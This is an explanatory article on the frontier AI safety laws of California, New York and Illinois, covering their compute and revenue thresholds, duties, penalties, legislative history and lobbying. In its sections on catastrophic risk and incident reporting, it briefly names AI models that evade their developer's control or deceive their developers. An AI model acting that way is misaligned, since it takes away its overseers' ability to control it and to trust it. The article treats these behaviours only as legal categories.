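# State laws on frontier AI safety in the United States: California, New York and Illinois

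## What the state laws are and which states have them

State laws on frontier AI safety require developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models to publish how they guard against catastrophe and to report dangerous incidents to a state agency. "Frontier" is the industry's term for the most capable current models, such as those that run the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Three states have enacted such a law. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), and Illinois the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law.

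The three states share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls "the same core regulatory template." The definitions are the same, apart from small differences in wording, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California statute in a database of AI laws; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws apply to a frontier developer, meaning a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties fall on a large frontier developer, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

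Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. There are four kinds of critical safety incident, including deaths or injuries after a theft of the model and certain deceptions by the model. A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risks from using its own models inside the company.

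California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed an amended version, which she had negotiated with legislators, to replace it, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed his state's law on July 6, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois raises the bar for frontier AI governance* (2026), or on July 7, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

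| Law | Signed | In effect | Administering agency | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | First of the three, and the only one in force during 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 19, 2025; final version March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | An office within the Department of Financial Services | The office has a general power to write rules |
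| Illinois, SB 315 | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Yearly audit by an independent third party |

From January 2027, Illinois requires large frontier developers to register with the state and all frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The safety framework and audit requirements take effect a year later. Latham & Watkins described the audit requirement as the first in U.S. law. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that California Governor Newsom had also signed legislation on independent audits by mid-September 2026. The contrast in the table therefore applies to the three frontier statutes as their governors signed them, and may not hold for the states' laws as a whole.

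### Bills in other states

No fourth state appears to have enacted a frontier safety law by early December 2026. Similar bills were pending in Michigan (H.B. 4668) and Massachusetts (S. 2630) as of June 2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The Michigan bill, which was not close to passage, would require outside evaluation, as Illinois does. The Massachusetts bill would leave it optional but require developers to disclose whether they used it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, published on October 22, 2026, covers only California, New York and Illinois. Connecticut enacted an AI law in 2026, according to Law360's *State Privacy & AI Watch*, but the American Enterprise Institute does not list it with the frontier laws.

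On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced two much stronger bills, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). AB 1 would let the state order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, and SB 27 would let it cap the computing resources used for frontier AI research. Both bills are still proposals, and none of the three existing state laws grants such powers.

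### Models, weights and computation

All three statutes define a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output," and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks." The definition covers a system that can draft a contract, debug software and explain a blood test, but not a program that only plays chess, however large it is. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

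Such a model contains a great many numbers, called model weights. They scale the signals that pass between the network's artificial neurons and so determine how an input becomes an output. At the start of training, the weights produce nonsense. The developer's computers run examples through the model, measure how far the output misses, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. The finished weights are, for practical purposes, the model, so anyone who copies them can run it without the developer's permission and can try to train away its safeguards. Each law therefore requires the safety framework to address the security of unreleased weights.

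Training computation, or "compute," is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The abbreviation FLOPs can mean either this total or the number of operations per second. The figure in the laws, 10^26, is a hundred trillion trillion. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need roughly 3,200 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips running without a pause would need just under four months. The count includes the original training run and later rounds such as fine-tuning (further training on selected material) and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

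A safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework," is a developer's document setting out its "technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks." In practice, it says which dangers the company tests for, which results it would consider concerning, and how it will respond to them.

### Two kinds of threshold

The laws rely on two kinds of threshold, and much of the debate about them is about how well the two fit together. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to develop a model, and it determines which developers the law covers. A capability threshold is a level of ability in the finished model, such as being able to give an untrained person expert help with a biological weapon, and it determines when a developer should apply stronger safeguards. The legislatures set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations but left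 the capability thresholds to the companies. Each large frontier developer must describe how it goes about "defining and assessing thresholds" beyond which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The statutes don't list any such thresholds or set a minimum level for them.

Compute is practical for the first purpose because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts and so know in advance whether the law will apply. California's legislature told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and asked it to favor tests that developers can apply early, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify.

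The weakness of the threshold is that it measures the compute used to train a model rather than the danger the model poses. A developer might reach a dangerous ability with less than 10^26 operations, in which case none of the duties would apply. In the findings at the start of SB 53 (AGORA's copy), the California legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. A model may also pass the threshold and turn out to be harmless, though the law would then require little more than paperwork from its developer.

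Capability thresholds track a model's danger more closely than compute thresholds do, but they are much harder to apply. Someone has to design a test and choose the score that counts as dangerous, and the test may not bring out everything the model can do. The results also arrive late, because a developer can't test a model until it has one. Anthropic's Mythos, which the company released on a restricted basis in April 2026, illustrates the difference. According to CSIS, the report that Mythos could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own prompted the White House to consider a government review of new models. The number of operations used to train Mythos would not have revealed that ability.

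### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The safety framework and the risk assessments concern one thing only, catastrophic risk, and its definition is therefore the real boundary of the laws. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property damage or losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

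- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, either a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The harm must come from a "single incident," so a model that committed thousands of unconnected small thefts would probably fall outside the definition, whatever the total loss. The clause on cyberattacks and crimes covers models that act alone. An attack in which a hacker closely directs the model at every stage arguably falls outside this clause, because the hacker is supervising the model, even if the damage runs to billions of dollars. A model's escape from its developer's control meets the definition only if there is also a foreseeable risk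 of harm on the required scale. The New York and Illinois acts exclude a fall in the value of a company's shares from the billion dollars.

The laws then make three exclusions. The first is for information that a model outputs but that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot claim this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same information. The second is for lawful activity of the federal government, which seems to include lawful military use. The third is for harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

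CSIS notes that European Union rules are broader, also covering disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm, and including large-scale manipulation among the risks. In the United States, many of the more everyday harms fall under other state laws, which regulate how people use AI, regardless of who built the model. Colorado's legislation covers automated decisions on matters such as jobs and loans, and Texas's prohibits AI systems for certain purposes, such as unlawful discrimination. California has laws of both types. In September 2026 Newsom signed a ban on dismissing or disciplining workers based solely on an AI system's output, one of the measures in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The ban applies even to employers that have never trained a model.

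### From voluntary commitments to legal duties

The largest developers had already promised much of what the laws now require. In May 2024, in connection with a summit in Seoul, leading AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary text with 20 signatories by CSIS's count. CSIS compared the Seoul text with the state bills, the European code of practice and a proposal by Anthropic, and found the same four elements in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, an assessment of risks, and measures to reduce them. In its findings, the California legislature wrote that the major developers had made such frameworks "an industry best practice," but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient." New York's legislature adopted almost the same passage.

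Most obviously, a binding law adds a penalty. A company that ignored its Seoul commitments risked embarrassment, but a large frontier developer that departs from its own framework now breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can sue. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum penalty is $1 million in California, while in New York and Illinois it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for companies with revenues above $500 million, so the penalty may matter less than the lawsuit and the resulting publicity.

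A statute also covers developers that never signed a voluntary commitment, and it makes promises harder to drop quietly. A large frontier developer may rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The state is also entitled to incident reports and confidential risk summaries, so it doesn't have to depend on what companies choose to share.

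The company, however, still decides what to promise. A developer with a vague framework runs less risk of violating it than a developer with an exact one, which creates an awkward incentive to be vague. It is also unclear who would notice a violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement in California would have to rest on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General." Illinois's yearly audit partly answers that objection. It does less about vague frameworks, since the auditor mainly judges whether the developer has complied with the law, and the law lets the developer choose the thresholds.

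## How the three laws were negotiated and passed

The three laws grew out of SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed that September. Wiener's next attempt became SB 53. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, but Governor Hochul insisted on rewriting it to resemble California's. In May 2026, Illinois adopted the text shared by California and New York and added an audit requirement.

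### SB 1047 and the veto

Like the present laws, SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, but only if the computing also cost more than $100 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) also covered developers that fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. The bill addressed "critical harm," which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. Other harms of similar gravity also counted.

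Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown," which meant halting the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. Critics called this a kill switch, and open-source developers worried about what it would do to models they had downloaded, but the duty did not cover copies outside the original developer's control. In *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already assured open-source developers that their downloads would contain no "immutable kill switch."

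After training a model, the developer could not release it, or use it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. An independent auditor would check compliance every year from 2026. A new Board of Frontier Models would approve regulations updating the compute thresholds, and companies that rented out large computing clusters would have to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

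The bill would have let the Attorney General sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The state could also have sought damages, including punitive damages. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared the developer's protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

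Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, supported it, as did Elon Musk. OpenAI opposed it, along with the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress. Several well-known researchers also opposed it, including Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, as did a group of California Democrats in Congress that included Nancy Pelosi. Opponents called its language vague and said it would strengthen the largest companies at the expense of smaller ones. Wiener softened the bill in August 2024, partly on industry advice, by removing a planned regulatory division and the threat of perjury charges. The Assembly then passed it 48–16 and the Senate 30–9.

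Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill selected models. Because it covered only the largest and most expensive ones, he wrote, it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Still, he rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting and allowed that a California-only approach "may well be warranted."

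These reasons don't fully explain the veto. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and depends no more on where people use a model than the vetoed bill did. The veto message also called for "severe consequences for bad actors," but SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million. The two bills cover nearly the same models, but SB 53 imposes much lighter duties and less liability. The vetoed bill's duties and liability were probably the real obstacle, though Newsom never said so.

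On the day he vetoed SB 1047, the governor announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, was one of three leaders of the resulting working group. Wiener drew much of the basis for SB 53 from the group's June 2025 report, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy.

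### The amendments to SB 53

SB 53 kept its predecessor's focus on frontier models and its whistleblower protections, but did not include a shutdown requirement or a bar on releasing models. Amendments narrowed the bill further in September 2025, days before the final votes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for the September 11 hearing, lists more than a dozen changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns."

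An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030. Removing this requirement helped the large frontier developers, who now face no outside check under the law on whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The audits would also have given the Attorney General a regular source of evidence. Committee staff pointed out that the governor's working group had stressed independent evaluation, so the amended bill departed on this point from the report it was based on.

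The revenue threshold for the heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million a year. Developers with revenues between the two figures no longer had to write a framework, but the largest companies gained nothing. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected to any revenue threshold. They argued that small companies can build dangerous models too, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the working group's report supported their argument. The argument is reasonable as a point about risk, but dropping the threshold would also have placed the same burden on the largest companies' smaller competitors.

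Finally, the Attorney General lost the power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the legislature, which can ignore them. This gave developers more certainty and a chance to lobby against any change before it becomes law. Legislators kept control of the law's scope, but the state gave up its quickest way to keep up with the technology.

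Several smaller amendments also favored developers:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection, which leaves out the external testers whom companies hire to probe their models.
- Summaries of the risks from internal use became confidential reports to the state, where the earlier text had required publication.
- The theft of a model's weights became reportable only if it resulted in death or injury.

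Cities and counties lost the power to regulate frontier models themselves, and the federal government gained the exclusion for its lawful activity.

It is clearer who gained from these changes than who requested them. San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet that investigated the lobbying in both states, asked for Wiener's correspondence with the industry. Wiener did not respond, and legislative officials declined to release the documents. The outlet found that Anthropic, the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, had spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill.

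The trade groups still objected. In their letter to the Assembly committee, they called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. Anthropic wrote in support of the bill, saying it would "formalize practices" that the company and many competitors already followed. Anthropic also argued that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models could feel growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete.

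### New York's original bill

The RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Its sponsors, Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, wanted a stronger law than California's. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to any company, regardless of revenue, that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. Its definition of a frontier model also included some models that developers made by "knowledge distillation," the training of a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million. This would have covered smaller models from companies that had already met the $100 million threshold.

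Under the bill's central provision, a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. "Deploy" included the company's own use of the model, except for training, testing and legal compliance, so the ban could have applied even to a model kept in-house. Developers would not have needed a license or an agency's approval before releasing a model. They would have judged the risk themselves, and the Attorney General could then have asked a court to overrule them.

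Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including any theft of model weights that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been harmed. They would have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Penalties would have run up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill did not require an independent audit. An early print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* included a section on employees' rights, but legislators removed it.

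### The governor's rewrite

New York's governor has unusual power to change a bill after it has passed, through a process called a chapter amendment. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the governor negotiates changes with the sponsor and legislative leaders, then signs the original bill, and the leaders introduce a second bill containing the changes. In December 2025, Governor Hochul sent back a draft that crossed out the whole RAISE Act and replaced it with California's text almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused.

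The sponsors refused at first, then won some concessions. Hochul signed the original on condition that the legislature amend it, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) recounts. The replacement removed the ban on release and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million and $3 million. It also replaced the spending test with California's revenue threshold of $500 million. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) criticized that threshold for missing companies that have billions in venture capital but few sales, and foreign developers with lower revenues. The replacement also dropped the distillation clause and made theft of weights reportable only if someone died or was injured.

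The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and the duty to report begins once a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. New York requires a safety framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each risk, whereas Hochul's draft would have accepted a description of its general approach. The amended text from the New York State Senate also includes a disclosure duty for large developers and a rulemaking power. The rewrite added some duties that the original lacked, such as a transparency report with each new model and regular summaries of the risks from internal use, though critics of the deal tend not to mention them.

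San Francisco Public Press put the overlap between New York's text and California's at about 95 percent and concluded that New York had replaced an early-warning system with paperwork after a disaster. That criticism is fair for stolen model weights but too strong for the law as a whole, because a developer must still report a model that deceives it in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt.

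### The lobbying in New York

Much of the spending on the RAISE Act came between the June vote and the December signature. Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI President Greg Brockman and others, attacked both the bill and Bores, who was running for Congress. The fund said in an advertisement that the act "creates a chaotic patchwork of state rules" (WRVO, 2025). The American Innovators Network, a group of startups backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements and sent text messages to New Yorkers. Alphabet and Meta also concentrated their state lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The American Prospect reported that technology interests had held fundraisers for Hochul in the weeks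 before she rewrote the bill.

Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. The pressure clearly existed, but it is harder to tell how much of the result it explains. Supporters of the bill were raising money for Hochul too, including at an event Bores co-hosted in October 2025 that brought her campaign nearly $250,000. Her draft also went further than Tech:NYC, the city's technology association and one of the main lobbying groups, had asked. According to sources cited in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's.

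A wish for uniform state laws may explain part of the difference. President Trump was preparing an executive order against state AI laws that same month, and a New York law that used California's wording was harder to attack as part of a patchwork. Hochul presented the result as a national standard. Industry pressure favored the same outcome, so it's impossible to tell from the outcome alone which mattered more.

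### Illinois

In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic first backed different bills. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have protected a frontier developer from liability for deaths or serious injuries of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would have had to publish a safety plan, but the bill gave nobody the means to enforce it. In a statement for *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic supported SB 3261, which combined safety plans and incident reports with liability for certain harms to children.

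Legal scholars sided with the critics of SB 3444. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that a company's state of mind is usually irrelevant under the law on highly dangerous activities, and that proving intent in an AI case would be very hard. OpenAI defended the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. The last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) is a February 18 referral to a Senate panel on AI and social media.

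The legislature passed SB 315 instead of either company's bill. SB 315 had been idle since April 2025 when senators revived it in May 2026 and replaced its contents. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a record of the bill's progress, shows that it passed both chambers within 16 days of the first amendment. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed that amendment on May 11. The Senate adopted it and three others on May 21 and passed the bill 52–5 the same day. The House approved the bill 110–0 on May 27.

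OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favor of SB 315. OpenAI said it supported the bill because it wanted a national standard focused on the most capable models, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. SB 315 did not include the liability protection OpenAI had sought, or the liability for harm to children in a different bill that Anthropic had favored. Both companies settled for the common text with an audit requirement added.

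The audit drew most of the opposition. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network told senators that it would be expensive for startups with few or no lawyers, and that it broke with the idea of three states following one framework. The first objection is weak as the text is written, since the audit applies only to developers with revenues above $500 million. Kudon answered that this sum would come to seem small as AI companies grew. TechNet made a better point, that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them.

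Senate Republican leader John Curran had complained that nothing in the first draft would stop his next-door neighbor from acting as an auditor. The later amendments set qualifications for auditors, specified what an audit must contain, and protected companies' proprietary information. They also postponed the audit requirement to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the act. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that the changes answered concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that favors regulation. Curran became a co-sponsor on the day of the House vote.

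### Must a law match what companies already do?

One reading of this history is that a state can enact a frontier safety law only if it requires little more than the leading companies already do. Anthropic's letter on SB 53 seems to confirm this, and a comparison of the six texts also seems to at first.

| Text | Bar on releases with unreasonable risk | Independent audit | Maximum penalty | Result |
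|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes | Yearly from 2026 | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Vetoed |
| SB 53 before the September 2025 amendments | No | From 2030 | $10 million | Narrowed |
| SB 53 as signed | No | No | $1 million | In force |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Yes | No | $10 million, then $30 million | Signed on condition of a rewrite |
| RAISE Act, final version | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million | Effective 2027 |
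| SB 315 | No | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Effective 2027, audit from 2028 |

This reading is too broad, because much of SB 1047 was also close to company practice. Committee staff wrote in June 2024 that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement." SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act differed from the three enacted laws in that a court could have found a company's judgment of risk wrong and held it liable for releasing the model. The enacted laws leave that judgment to the company and punish it for failing to publish or report, misleading the public, or breaking its own framework. It is more accurate to say that states have enacted duties to disclose and to keep promises, but have so far failed to establish a lasting limit on acceptable risk.

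Illinois's audit requirement is the best evidence against the broad version. California removed the same kind of requirement in September 2025 to satisfy opponents. Eight months later, Illinois passed one over the objections of two trade groups, with no House votes against it. By September 2026, Newsom had signed legislation on independent audits. The limits of what can pass have therefore moved quickly, but the narrower pattern still holds, because the Illinois auditor checks compliance and doesn't rule on whether a model is safe enough to release.

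Company support was not sufficient either, since OpenAI's liability bill fared poorly. California's legislature passed SB 1047 and New York's passed the original RAISE Act, both of which went well beyond current practice, but each state's governor stopped the stronger text. Two governors' decisions are weak evidence for a general rule about what states can enact. California will soon provide another case, because the two stronger bills introduced there in December 2026 will go to a new governor after Newsom's term ends in January 2027.

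## Which models and companies are covered

Each of the three laws applies a compute test to the model (10^26 operations) and a revenue test to the company ($500 million). A developer that meets only the compute test has a short list of duties, and one that meets both tests has all the duties in the law. A company that only uses or hosts someone else's model, such as a bank that runs its customer service on ChatGPT, has no duties under these laws.

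Under the statutes, a start-up with no revenue must still publish a transparency report and report incidents if its model is large enough, although the fines apply only to large frontier developers. Some summaries, including the one by CSIS, incorrectly treat the revenue test as a condition of being covered at all.

### The compute test

Each model's computing figure is a running total that includes later training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also counts any "other material modifications" the developer makes, and New York and Illinois use the same words. The total apparently excludes a company's abandoned runs and small trial models, since the text mentions only the original run and later changes to the same model.

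In California and New York, a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training" of a model on which they intend to use more than 10^26 operations. A company that plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations therefore becomes a frontier developer on the first day of training, perhaps months before the run passes 10^26. This early status has limited effects, because the transparency report isn't due until the developer makes the model available to outsiders. But the company must already report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois, it also may not punish safety staff who report a serious danger.

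The Illinois act omits the other two laws' wording about intention. It covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of," a frontier model and defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could argue that an unfinished model doesn't meet this definition until its training exceeds that threshold. That reading would give the word "initiates" almost no effect, so a court would probably interpret the Illinois act like the other two.

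### A worked example

Engineers usually estimate the computation in a training run with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, computing the model's output takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Many current models use only some of their weights for any given token, and for these models the formula includes only the active parameters.

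Suppose a model has 200 billion active parameters and its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations

This is just under half the threshold. To cross it with this kind of training alone, the developer would need about 83 trillion tokens. Suppose instead that the developer adds reinforcement learning, at a cost of another 6 × 10^25 operations. The total becomes:

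4.8 × 10^25 + 6 × 10^25 = 1.08 × 10^26 operations

The model is now 8 percent over the threshold for a frontier model. In California and New York, a developer that had planned the reinforcement learning from the outset was a frontier developer as soon as the first run began. If the developer decided on the reinforcement learning later, it became a frontier developer when it made that decision and continued training.

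Because the margin is so thin, the method of counting matters. In reinforcement learning, the model writes out attempts at problems, which takes a good deal of computation, and the training then rewards the good ones. "Computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes writing the attempts, but this isn't explicit in any of the laws. If a quarter of the 6 × 10^25 operations went into writing attempts and the developer left them out, the total would be 9.3 × 10^25 and the model would fall below the threshold.

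### The revenue test and the duties at each step

The revenue test covers gross revenue from every line of business, wherever the company earns it. It also includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that the developer controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. Google's advertising sales therefore count toward the total for its AI laboratory. An investor with a minority stake usually doesn't control the developer, so the investor's revenue normally doesn't count.

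Because the test uses sales from the previous calendar year, a start-up that passed $500 million in sales in March 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. Illinois then allows another 90 days before the yearly audit requirement begins.

| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with each new model | Basic facts, such as release date and intended uses | Also summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
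| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and none about compliance with its own framework |
| No retaliation against safety staff (California and Illinois) | Yes | Yes, plus an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Safety framework | No | Yes |
| Summaries to the state of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Registration and a share of the state's costs (New York and Illinois) | No | Yes |
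| Yearly independent audit (Illinois, from 2028) | No | Yes |

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that most of California's requirements apply only when a developer meets both tests. A smaller developer must publish only its website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It doesn't have to say whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities.

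### Why the laws count computation

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report on models above that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but CSIS notes that the threshold remained the reference point for most state bills.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make computation attractive to regulators. Outsiders can detect it, because large training runs need buildings full of chips that draw a great deal of power. Governments can restrict access to it by controlling chip sales. Computation is also a quantity, unlike "dangerous ability". The state laws depend mostly on this last property, since they neither search for training runs nor limit access to chips.

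Computation also tracks ability reasonably well on average. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, has used this relationship to estimate how much computation went into a model from its scores on standard tests. For models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough for studying trends but poor for deciding who falls under a statute. With an error of that size, a model estimated at 1.5 × 10^26 operations could have taken 7 × 10^25 or 3.3 × 10^26.

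The relationship also changes as training methods improve. Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, used more training data than any earlier model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and reports a suspicion that xAI lacked its rivals' more efficient methods. As such methods spread, developers need fewer operations to reach any given ability, so more models with that ability fall below a fixed threshold.

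This matters less for the leading models than for those close behind. Training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026), so the biggest companies are unlikely to fall below the 10^26 threshold. A competitor that reaches the same ability slightly later, using better methods and less computation, might never reach the threshold. That delay can be short. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by only four months since January 2026.

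Distillation creates a similar gap, because it can transfer some of a large model's ability to a small one at a fraction of the cost. The small model is not a modified version of the large one, so the computation used for the large model apparently doesn't count toward the small model's total. CSIS doubts that the distillation clause in New York's original bill would have solved the problem, because developers might find other ways to make small models powerful.

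The laws also do not count the computation that developers or users use to run a finished model. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, produce better answers by working through a problem at length before they reply. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to estimate the total training computation of these two models from their test scores. The same model can therefore be much more capable when its user lets it work for hours instead of seconds, but its legal status does not change.

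Finally, developers calculate their own training totals. Ansari found that both the European Union's rules and the Biden order relied on self-reported figures, with no independent way to check them. The state laws have the same weakness and are worse in one respect, because they don't require the transparency report to include the training total. A company that estimates its own model used 9.9 × 10^25 operations has no duty under these laws to tell anyone. Cloud providers' billing records could serve as a partial check, since providers already track how many chips a customer uses and for how long. But those records would not show what a developer does in its own data centers, and a customer could split a training run among several providers.

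For all these weaknesses, the threshold picks out most of the companies that legislators were worried about.

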